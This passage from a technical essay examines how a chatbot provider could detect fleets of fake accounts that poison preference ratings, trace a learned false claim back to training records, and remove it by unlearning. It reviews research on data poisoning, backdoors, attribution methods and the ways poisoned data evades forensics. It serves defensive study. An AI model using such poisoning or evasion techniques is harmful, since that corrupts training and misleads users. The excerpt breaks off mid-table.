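where $r$ is the recall, $F$ the size of the fleet, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $H$ the number of honest accounts. More than half of the flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of honest users, because honest users outnumber the fleet by 1,249 to one.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, if the provider can do it without losing recall:

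| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,996 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 88% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 99% |

A precision of 42% may well be good enough for deleting training records. At two ratings per account, the provider would mistakenly delete about 1,000 honest ratings, or 0.1% of them, while removing the ratings from 360 of the 400 fleet accounts. These figures don't show whether the remaining 40 accounts can still do harm.

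A ban needs stronger evidence, because about 500 innocent people would lose their chat history and perhaps a tool they work with, and most wouldn't know what evidence to dispute. Using the 0.01% detector would still mean banning 50 innocent people to catch 360 fake accounts. A public accusation needs even more evidence, because the provider has to show both that the accounts belong together and who ran them. At 42% precision, a provider that published its list as "860 accounts controlled by a herbal medicine firm" would be wrong about most of them.

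Even when there is no fleet, the same detector flags 500 of 500,000 honest accounts, so its precision is zero. If it ran every month and flagged different accounts each time, it would flag 6,000 innocent accounts in a year. Finding 500 flagged accounts therefore does not prove that an attack is under way.

A second check can remove most of the honest accounts from the list. If a reviewer correctly confirms 95% of the 360 fleet accounts and wrongly confirms 5% of the 500 honest ones, 342 fleet accounts and 25 honest ones remain, a precision of 93%. This assumes that the reviewer and the detector make unrelated mistakes, but they may not, since a classroom of pupils on one network looks suspicious to both. Starting from the subject also helps, as it did when counting pairs, because only 100 of the 500 accounts that liked the extract are honest. Those 100 already resemble the fleet in what they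 rated, so the 0.1% rate would not apply to them, and a detector that uses ratings as evidence might flag 20. Even then, the list would contain 360 fleet accounts and 20 honest ones, a precision of 95%.

All of this assumes that the provider knows its recall, which is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, it can check a sample of flagged accounts by hand, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap, but it has no list of the accounts it missed. To estimate recall, staff could open 400 test accounts, rate answers as an operator would, and count how many the detector finds. The share found estimates recall only for operators who behave like the staff.

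Another borrows a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose shared connections expose 200 accounts and similar prompts expose 180, with 90 accounts on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the fleet's estimated size is

$$\frac{200 \times 180}{90} = 400$$

Together the lists contain 290 different accounts, so about 110 are still missing. If careless accounts tend to appear on both lists, though, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. With 150 accounts on both lists, the estimate would be 240, and the provider would think it had found nearly the whole fleet.

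### When hardly any ratings are left

The chatbot example assumes that honest accounts vastly outnumber fake ones, which isn't always true. ERC-8004 is a set of public registries on blockchains where people and programs can rate AI agents, so that strangers can judge whether to do business with them. Anyone can create the digital wallets used to submit ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all of the more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains from the system's launch in January and February 2026 until May 13.

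| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed score they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On two of the three blockchains, deleting the suspect ratings left most rated agents with no ratings. The system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but they can easily evade that rule if a second wallet costs next to nothing. Reviewers didn't have to prove they had paid for a service, and Xiong and colleagues found that ratings rarely came with evidence of a real interaction.

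The percentages are based on what the researchers flagged, and nobody has a list of the true fakes to check them against. A new marketplace might also attract testers who openly create many wallets without meaning to deceive anyone. In that case, some of the agents left with no ratings after the flagged ones were removed would have been reviewed only by developers trying out the system.

A chatbot provider would be in a better position after a deletion like that, because a model that loses all its ratings on one subject still has everything it learned from other text, whereas an agent without ratings has no reputation. For the herbal extract, deleting all 500 favourable ratings would discard 100 honest opinions and leave the model roughly where it was before. The danger is in treating the remaining ratings as the honest view. If the detector removed 360 fake likes and every honest like but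 kept a handful of dislikes, training would push the model against the extract based on very few people's ratings.

### Real people who act together

In a fleet, one operator pretends to be many users. Real people also coordinate, as in the Reddit community r/poison, and their accounts can look much like a fleet's in the data. If 400 members of such a forum agreed to reward the same answer on the same evening, their ratings would share a subject, a direction and a time, but their accounts would not share a network, device or phone supplier.

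Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied this kind of coordination in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the people who supply data agree to plant a signal in it, such as an unusual character in a résumé, together with the label they want the system to learn. Success is the chance that the system gives that label to someone who uses the signal. For an ideal classifier, it is at least

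$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the original data that already contains the signal. Take 400 people among 500,000, so that $\alpha$ is 0.08%. If one in 10,000 ordinary records contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 88% of the time. If one in 1,000 does, the formula guarantees nothing. A tiny group can therefore steer a classifier on a rare enough signal. The researchers tested their theory on a language model that identified skills from the résumés of freelancers on a gig platform, and found that very small groups could have a large effect. Those participants changed their own data and its labels, whereas a chatbot's users can only rate what it writes.

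The argument for removing such a group's influence is that other users get the same bad answer whoever caused it. A false claim about blood pressure is just as dangerous when 400 people sincerely support it. Members of a forum may also try to spoil the model by giving high ratings to answers they know are wrong, in which case their ratings don't express a preference.

Providers collect ratings to learn what people want, and people have always organised to be heard. Freelancers might agree to mark down answers that undervalue their work, and patients might mark down answers that repeat an outdated view of their illness. Each of them is one person with one account. A provider that deleted their ratings as manipulation would be choosing which customers' opinions count, and it would have an incentive to exclude its critics.

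Providers should probably treat fleets of fake users differently from real users who coordinate. A provider can delete a fake fleet's ratings without considering whether the claim they support is true, because the users behind them do not exist. When the users are real, the response should depend on what they are asking for. If they are promoting a false claim, staff can correct the model with good evidence and leave the accounts alone. If they want to change the tone or length of answers, or whose point of view an answer takes, they have as much right to influence the model as anyone else. A limit on the group's total weight would still stop 400 people from deciding for everyone.

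The distinction between a real group and a fleet is less clear when the group's members each open five extra accounts. The provider would then want to keep one rating per person and drop the rest, but that requires linking each person's accounts, which ordinary users have reason to dislike.

### What linking reveals about everyone else

A provider has to compare the connections, devices and habits of 500,000 accounts to find a fleet of 400. The results also reveal relationships between ordinary users. Two accounts that share a home connection every night probably belong to a couple, and thirty that share a clinic's network on Tuesday mornings may belong to patients in the same therapy group. None of these people chose to tell the provider about one another. An employee, a thief or a government with a court order could learn of these relationships from the results, even if no one had typed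 a name.

Investigating accounts is more intrusive than flagging them, because someone may have to read what people wrote. The conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi allegedly passed to Claude came from customers, most of whom did not know that Anthropic would receive them. In that traffic, Anthropic found hundreds of people's names, email addresses and company data, as well as working passwords for official systems. Its report describes several of the users' projects but does not name the users. Anthropic could hardly have exposed the practice without examining these conversations, but the customers who wrote them had done nothing to harm the company.

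Sharing evidence between companies spreads the same risk. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, and the agencies want more sharing. A list of a proxy network's addresses reveals little about any one person, but a list of 860 suspected accounts would give rival companies, and perhaps the government, the details of 500 innocent users. A correction might never reach everyone who had received the list.

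The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the stolen data is less useful. If a provider did this to everyone on the list, the 500 honest people on it would get worse answers without knowing it. Users would at least know if they were asked for proof of identity. Anthropic can require it from users who show signs of abuse and bans those who fail to provide it, which would be hardest on people who have no documents.

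Narrowing the search to one subject first protects privacy as well as making chance matches rarer. Watching the totals requires no account data, and in the herbal-extract case the provider then compares only 500 accounts, leaving out the other 499,500 users. Nobody has to read any chats unless those 500 accounts contain a dense group. However, recall is lower, because the search would miss a fleet that never causes a visible jump in the totals.

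## Whether a changed behaviour can be traced back to the records that caused it

By the time someone notices that the model recommends the herbal extract, the provider may have removed the user IDs from its ratings, leaving it unable to link the accounts. The provider still has the suspicious answer, the model that generated it and the stored feedback records, so it can start from the answer and look for the records that caused it.

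When the behaviour involves an obscure extract, searching for its name would find many of the records that caused the change, along with some that mention the extract but had no effect on the model. Other behaviours can't be found by keyword. In Hillel and colleagues' coding experiment, for example, ratings taught a model to leave out a security check. Data attribution tries to measure how much each record affected the model. Its best results come mostly from image classifiers, and no published test appears to have used it to trace ratings from a fleet of accounts.

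### A score for every record

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training record had counted slightly more. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on $n$ records, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on record $i$. Suppose record $i$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the new weights $\theta(\varepsilon)$ satisfy

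$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_j(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how the weights start to move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i(\theta^*) = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the same matrix that the influence-based edit of a trained model uses. The last step connects the weights to the suspicious answer. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of that answer, the chain rule gives record $i$ the score

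$$I_i = \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

The first gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The second, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the record moves them. A positive score means the record made the answer more likely. Deleting the record is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that $f$ will change by $-I_i/n$.

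As with the influence-based edit, the result for a chatbot is only approximate. The widely used EK-FAC method replaces the full Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer. Another method needs less computation because it omits the Hessian and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, as FoolsGold does when it compares contributors. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried both on a language model and found EK-FAC only slightly better.

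Storage is a problem too, because each record has its own gradient. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the products that the formula needs. At that size, a million ratings would take up 256 gigabytes instead of 160 terabytes. Compressing 100,000 records took 11.1 hours, but calculating the scores afterwards took 92 seconds, so a provider that kept the compressed gradients could investigate each new suspicious answer quickly. However, the uncompressed gradients covered only a small LoRA add-on, and would be much larger for a provider that trains all the weights.

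### Four hundred records that all teach the same thing

Suppose the fleet's 400 ratings raised the chance that the model recommends the extract from 5% to 65%. If each rating contributed equally, it would account for 0.15 percentage points. To detect the effect of one rating, the provider would have to retrain the model without it and sample roughly 800,000 answers each from the original and retrained models. Even then, random variation between training runs would probably hide the difference.

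The true effect of deleting one rating may be even smaller, because the other 399 still teach the same thing. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, worked this out for a simple two-class classifier whose training data contain identical copies of one record. In simplified notation, their result is

$$\text{effect of deleting } k \text{ copies} \approx \frac{k\,s}{1 - k\,h}$$

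where $s$ is the predicted effect of deleting one copy and $h$ is, roughly, that copy's share of all the training data that bear on the same question. If the fleet's 400 records make up 95% of what the model learned from about the extract, then $400h = 0.95$ and deleting them all has an effect of $8{,}000\,s$. Deleting a single record would show only about 1/8,000 of the fleet's effect. On a popular question, where the fleet supplied 5% of the relevant data, the correction would be small. Scoring records one at a time is therefore least informative on obscure subjects, which are also where a fleet has the most power.

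The usual remedy is group influence, which adds up the scores of all the records in a group. In the example, the sum would be $400\,s$, a twentieth of the true effect but still 400 times the score of any one record. Koh and colleagues tested such sums on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related records, covering between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group in turn. The sums usually underestimated the effects but put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

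This is encouraging because an investigator mostly needs the ranking. However, Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. They tested only logistic regressions, which are much simpler than a chatbot, and left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

Language models show the same redundancy. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore did reflect the examples' influence, but hardly any individual example was necessary. Training on a random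 5% of the examples, about 295, was enough to produce the behaviour.

### Clearing the innocent clusters

Deleting whole clusters avoids much of this problem. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one input that a poisoned classifier gets wrong and groups the training records by their effect on the model's weights. It then uses a quick form of unlearning to remove a cluster's influence and tests the input again. If the attack works as well as before, it treats the cluster as innocent and excludes it from the search. It divides the remaining records again and repeats the test until only the poisoned ones are left.

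The method had a precision of over 98.4% and a recall of over 96.8% across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. It also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

A rating fleet could be harder to isolate. Suppose the clustering split its ratings into two groups of 200. Removing either group would leave 200 ratings, twice the number that first had a measurable effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. A provider that only checked whether the model still recommended the extract might conclude that neither group was responsible. It would do better to measure how much less likely the recommendation became after each removal.

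Poison Forensics did much worse in later tests. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tried it on models that complete computer code, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. It missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. They explain that attackers write the poisoned code to look harmless, so it does not form a separate cluster. Jia and colleagues also report that the method does worse on unbalanced data.

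### Working back from one wrong answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces a wrong prediction to poisoned training images using only one affected test image. It calculates each training image's influence on the prediction, then recalculates it several times, each time after giving the test image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. The poisoned images' scores tend to fall sharply every time, because the changes break the association the model learned from them, while clean images' scores show no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if its score falls far enough after nearly all the changes.

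They tested it on standard sets of 50,000 small photographs, with three attacks. The frequency attack hides a faint pattern across the whole image, Witches' Brew makes tiny changes but leaves the labels correct, and BadNet adds a small patch in one corner. On the set with 100 categories, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Poisoned images | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Δ-Influence recall | Δ-Influence precision |
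|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 125 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | 125 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| BadNet | 350 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

On this set and a similar one with ten categories, retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six tests. With plain EK-FAC scores, the rate fell below 5% in three of the six.

The method's precision is low, however. It flagged about 4,300 images to find all 125 in the frequency attack. If the same error rates applied to the herbal-extract fleet, the provider would flag about 84,000 honest ratings along with the fleet's 400, a precision of about 0.5%. Deleting 8% of all ratings might be tolerable, but the list would be useless for deciding whose accounts to ban.

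Tracing is more precise when there are more bad answers to work from. In a test of a BadNet attack on a set of larger photographs, using five affected images instead of one raised precision from 49.0% to 66.7%, while recall stayed at 100%. A chatbot provider could easily collect more bad answers by asking about the extract in different ways.

Starting from bad answers would also work better than starting from a training record already under suspicion. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image on the ten-category set, they found only 8.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack still worked every time.

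All these results come from image classifiers. For a chatbot, a provider might reword the question about the extract and pair it with an unrelated answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether the scores of a fleet's ratings would then collapse, as the images' scores did.

### Tests on preferences

Min and colleagues tested a case closer to user ratings. They trained a reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the choices to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour flattery. They then looked for the training pairs that most worsened the model's performance on a small set of trustworthy comparisons.

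The ROC-AUC was 0.80 for the length bias and 0.711 for flattery, where 0.5 is chance. As few as 50 trustworthy comparisons were enough, but performance fell to 0.620 when those comparisons came from a different dataset. The method also found errors that nobody had planted in the original dataset, where people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

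A method with an AUC of 0.80 can help choose which pairs a person should check, but it can't pick out a small fleet. If the scores for fleet and honest ratings followed bell curves of equal width, finding 80% of the fleet would mean flagging about 36% of honest ratings. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged ratings would belong to the fleet.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a behaviour that nobody had planted. Preference tuning had made the open model Olmo 2 more willing to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting rule, such as a 50-word limit. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, collected 150 prompts that the model refused before this tuning and answered afterwards. They averaged the differences between the model's internal signals for the refusals and for the later answers to get a direction for the new behaviour. They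 then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful answers by 63%. Scoring the whole set cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read every pair. The scoring subtracts a rejected answer, which a thumbs-up doesn't include, so a provider would have to supply one, perhaps from an earlier checkpoint.

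This search required the researchers to know which behaviour to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a later, broader search for changes in a preference dataset. According to Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, the search revealed that preference tuning had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Researchers would probably not have thought to test for that. A similar search might reveal a fleet's second claim, such as one about a rival drug's side effects, before any user reported it.

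### When the search finds nothing useful

Attribution can fail when no small set of records caused the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

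Training on coding problems alone also produced many of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them, and that almost any chat training brought them out. The fleet's claim is much narrower, so it should be easier to trace. Still, if the model had already learned from the web to be enthusiastic about the extract, the ratings might not be the main cause.

The same methods did better on a narrower problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked most suspicious.

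| Method | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | none | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Classifier on the model's internal signals | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Reading the text worked much better than using influence scores, which makes sense when the financial advice is obviously bad. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that incidental words can also skew influence scores. A search that starts from one answer about blood pressure might therefore return mostly other records about blood pressure.

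Gao and colleagues' own system, CodeTracer, also relies on reading the training files. A language model describes the unsafe pattern in a bad code completion, a search retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and the model judges whether each contains the pattern. CodeTracer missed no more than 3% of the poisoned files. In one typical test it also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. Tracing one bad completion cost $0.33.

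For the herbal extract, a system like this would probably find nearly all 500 favourable ratings, including the 100 from honest users. Insecure code is a problem whoever wrote it, but an honest rating and a fleet's rating can contain the same words and have the same effect on the model, so they can't be distinguished by reading them or by comparing their influence scores.

Someone could also misuse the search to remove honest users' ratings. Gao and colleagues assume that people report bad completions truthfully. If the extract's manufacturer reported correct warnings about the extract as the work of a fleet, the provider might trace those warnings to honest ratings and delete the ratings. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports first.

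### What a chatbot provider would have to measure

If the provider uses a reward model, the ratings affect the chatbot only through that model. The provider would first have to check whether the reward model scores the false answer too highly, and then trace that score to the ratings. Min and colleagues tested only the second step.

The provider would also need the right checkpoint. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them and only partly carried over to other models. A provider that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, might have to calculate a rating's influence on the checkpoint that learned from it, which could be hundreds of versions old.

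### Adding up the scores by account

Research on federated learning offers a way to go from tracing records to tracing contributors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server saves the shared model and each device's updates at certain rounds of training. When the finished model gets an input wrong, the method uses the saved updates to work out which devices pushed it towards that error. *UTrace* (2024) scores each contributor by how closely their most relevant records match the gradient of the wrong answer. This suits an attack spread over several contributors because it doesn't rely on deleting them one at a time to see whether the error disappears.

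A chatbot provider could do something similar with linked accounts. For a group $G$ of accounts, the combined score is

$$S_G = \sum_{a \in G}\;\sum_{i \in a} I_i$$

where $i \in a$ means every record from account $a$. The sum can turn weak evidence about single ratings into strong evidence about a group. With bell curves, an AUC of 0.80 means that a fleet's ratings score 1.19 standard deviations higher than honest ones on average. For 20 accounts with one rating each, averaging reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, so the gap grows to about 5.3 standard deviations. Twenty honest accounts chosen at random would reach the fleet's average less than once in ten million tries.

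Real groups are not random, though. A pharmacology class that had just discussed the extract might also get a high combined score, so the provider would still need to look at how the accounts were linked.

The provider can also start with the highest-scoring ratings and check whether the accounts behind them share device marks. Suppose the top 5,000 ratings come from 5,000 accounts, of which 300 belong to the fleet, a precision of 6%. The 5,000 accounts form about 12.5 million pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a device mark, only about 12 pairs would match by chance. If the fleet's accounts shared such marks, they would stand out as a dense group. The provider could then search its other accounts for the same marks and perhaps find the 100 fleet accounts that were not among the 5,000.

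The closest published test grouped records by the AI model that wrote them. Twenty models wrote the answers in Olmo 2's preference data, and Goodfire counted how often each model's answer was the preferred one in the 3,000 most suspicious pairs. Dropping every pair that involved the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%, compared with 63% for removing individual pairs. But if all 20 models had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37% of the data, so some of the improvement may come from deleting more data. Each of the four ranking methods also picked a different set of four models. If people were banned this way, who got banned could depend on the method used.

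If the records no longer carry an account code, the provider can still score each rating, but it can't add up the scores by account, check whether the highest-scoring accounts share a device, or use a shared device to find ratings that the scores missed. It could group ratings by their wording or their effect on the model instead, but those groups would mix honest users who like the extract with the fleet. If the provider had attached group numbers to the records before removing the account codes, it could still add up the scores by group, but only for groups it had already suspected.

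## Whether removal works when part of the fleet is missed

A provider will probably miss some of the fleet's ratings however it searches, because careful accounts share few identifying traits with the others and some harmful ratings get low influence scores. The provider then deletes the ratings it found and keeps training on the rest.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named this problem corrective unlearning and compared methods for it. Retraining is the surest method when the list of bad records is complete, but it did badly when the list was incomplete. A rough edit of the weights, however, stopped one attack when only a tenth of the bad records were known. The paper used image classifiers, as does most of the work since then, and nobody appears to have published a test of removing a fleet's ratings from a chatbot, so the results apply to chatbots only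 by analogy.

### Retraining on what the search missed

Goel and colleagues added a small patch of white pixels to the corner of 500 of the 50,000 photographs in a standard training set, and gave all 500 the same label. The classifier learned to give that label to any photograph with the patch. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the 500 images to each removal method and measured how often the repaired classifier recognised patched photographs correctly.

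Retraining without the known attack images did not help when fewer than 80% of them were known, and the attack still worked at 80%. The 100 attack images that remained at 80% all taught the model the same simple rule, and none of the 49,500 clean photographs contradicted it because none had the patch.

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the known bad records, repaired the classifier when only 50 of the 500 bad images were known. It does no training, so the model could not relearn the rule from the 450 missed images. Those images also barely affected the importance scores, because they made up only 0.9% of the dataset. But the edit lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about nine percentage points, or three on a similar set with 100 categories, while retraining did not lower accuracy.

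Dampening failed completely in a second test, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining improved steadily as they revealed more of the swapped images. They attribute dampening's different results in the two tests to how concentrated the damage was. In the patch test, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the known bad images as to the rest, so shrinking those weights removed the rule. No weight reached 200 times in the cat and dog test, and the confusion was spread across weights that the classifier also needed to recognise either animal.

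The herbal-extract claim partly resembles both cases. It is narrow, like the patch, but a chatbot's answer about the extract probably relies on the same weights as its accurate answers about blood pressure. Nobody knows which case a fleet's ratings would resemble more.

The tests also favoured the defender because the known images were a random sample of the bad ones. A provider is more likely to find the careless accounts. If those accounts used a different style of prompt from the careful ones, the ratings it found would be a poor guide to the ones it missed.

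### The more regular the lesson, the fewer records it needs

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) examines why the results differ so much. It sorts removal tasks by discovery rate, the share of the bad records that the developer has found, and by regularity, how much the bad records resemble each other. Random labelling mistakes have low regularity, so a mislabelled image left in the data has little effect on how the model labels other images. Patched images have high regularity, so a few of them can teach the model the rule for all the others. In the paper's tests, retraining with some of the poison still undiscovered got worse more suddenly as regularity rose.

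A rating fleet is highly regular by this measure. That regularity makes it possible to link its accounts by the direction of their ratings, but it also makes any missed accounts more dangerous.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that a retrained model is not the gold standard when manipulated records remain in the data. A checkpoint from before the fleet's first rating is clean no matter how many accounts the provider missed. But resuming training from that checkpoint can reintroduce the fleet's influence, because the data the provider believes is clean may still include ratings from the missed accounts.

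Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues propose REM, a method designed for cases where the network will relearn the corruption from records that were missed. It adds new neurons to the network, edits the old ones to remove the corruption, and then steers whatever is relearned into the new neurons during further training. Afterwards it switches the new neurons off. REM was the only method they tried that did well on corruption of low, medium and high regularity, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted records found. They tested it on small image classifiers, whereas a chatbot would have to learn to distinguish a fleet's praise for the extract from honest praise in similar words.

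### A gentler way to dampen

Potion, Schoepf and colleagues' extension of dampening, addresses the lost accuracy. Its estimates of each weight's importance have fewer extreme values, so it shrinks fewer weights by mistake. It also starts with a mild edit and strengthens it only until the classifier's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known images falls below a fifth of its original level. A chatbot provider could similarly strengthen an edit until the model no longer preferred the false answer on the known prompts.

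On Goel and colleagues' patch attack, Potion repaired 93.7% of the damage on average, compared with 83.4% for plain dampening and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.7% to 1.4%. In the table, 100% means the model did as well as one retrained without any of the poison. The figures are averages over discovery rates from 10% to 100%, except in the second row.

| Attack on an image classifier | No repair | Retraining | Potion |
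|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, small photographs | 18% | 41% | 94% |
| The same, with one bad image known | 18% | 19% | 68% |
| White patch, larger photographs | 13% | 26% | 97% |
| Patch in a random corner | 56% | 65% | 98% |
| Faint wave across the whole image | 14% | 26% | 81% |
| White patch, 1,000 categories | 11% | 40% | 71% |

The wave was harder to remove than the patch, probably because it is mixed into the whole picture instead of sitting in one corner. When one bad image was known, Potion repaired only 24% of the wave's damage, and it did nothing against the moving patch. The wave may be a better comparison than the patch for a claim about a herbal extract, because such a claim is mixed into sentences that also contain true statements. Schoepf and colleagues left out swapped labels, arguing that images with swapped labels share nothing that an edit could remove.

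Removal can also go wrong when the list of flagged records includes innocent ones. Li and colleagues, whose tracing method flags many clean images along with the poisoned ones, tried five ways of removing the flagged images' influence on the model. Dampening removed the attacks but lowered accuracy considerably, because it also shrank weights that mattered for the clean images. Retraining removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy, and so did continuing to train the old model on the unflagged images.

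A provider therefore has reason to prefer dampening if its list misses records, and retraining if the list includes false alarms. The list for the herbal extract would probably have both problems. In the earlier example, a detector missed 40 of the 400 accounts and flagged about 500 honest ones. The provider could retrain without everything on that list, then dampen using only the few dozen ratings a person had checked. No study in this literature appears to have tested that combination.

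### When even a complete list is not enough

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave the removal methods every advantage that a provider would lack. Each method received the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. They tested eight methods, including gradient ascent, dampening and continued training on clean data. One model was an image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the records in four ways:

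- A targeted attack made tiny changes to training images so that the classifier would get one chosen photograph wrong.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 give the attacker's verdict on reviews that contained a trigger word.
- An indiscriminate attack lowered the classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Random noise, added to some records, did no harm but left a trace in the model that the researchers could measure.

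No method removed all four kinds of poison, and none consistently matched retraining. Continued training on clean data raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% after the strongest indiscriminate attack, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model, but it mostly failed against the targeted attack. Gradient ascent helped the image classifier against the targeted attack but didn't help GPT-2 against the backdoor, and after the indiscriminate attack it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

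Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. The first is distance. Removing poisoned records requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of ordinary ones, so a method with a tenth of the original computing power may run out of steps. The second is direction. Poison pushes the weights almost at right angles to the directions in which clean data push them. If $v$ is the change needed to undo the poison and $u$ is the direction of a training step on clean data, the useful part of the step is proportional to

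$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the cosine were 0.05, each step would undo only a twentieth as much of the poisoning as an equally long step in the direction exactly opposite to it.

The second explanation resembles Hillel and colleagues' account of why honest ratings fail to dilute a fleet's. If honest ratings of recipes and essays don't cancel the poison during training, more of them probably won't cancel it afterwards. A repair has to use the bad records themselves, or good records on the same subject. *Thought-Transfer* similarly concludes that its poisoned reasoning model would need specialised preference data to lose the bad behaviour and keep its useful skills. But the second explanation can't be complete, because Souly and colleagues did remove a language model's backdoor with enough clean data.

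These failures are consistent with dampening's success against the white patch, because the image attacks here spread faint changes across whole pictures and the charts for GPT-2 leave dampening out. The results do conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who removed a targeted attack of the same type by continued training. The two groups used different shares of poisoned data and different training settings, and nobody seems to have run both set-ups side by side. In a January 2026 revision, Pawelczyk and colleagues still concluded that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time."

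### How much of the fleet the provider has to find

Suppose that the harm from a fleet depends only on how many of its ratings remain in the data. If the fleet left $n$ ratings and the provider finds a share $R$ of them, then $n(1-R)$ remain. To keep that number below a harmful threshold $T$, the provider needs

$$R > 1 - \frac{T}{n}$$

Hillel and colleagues measured an effect from 100 poisoned ratings, so the table uses $T = 100$ as an illustration. They used small models, and 100 is the lowest number they report testing, not a proven limit. The table therefore also includes a lower and a higher threshold.

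| Ratings from the fleet | Recall needed if $T = 50$ | If $T = 100$ | If $T = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
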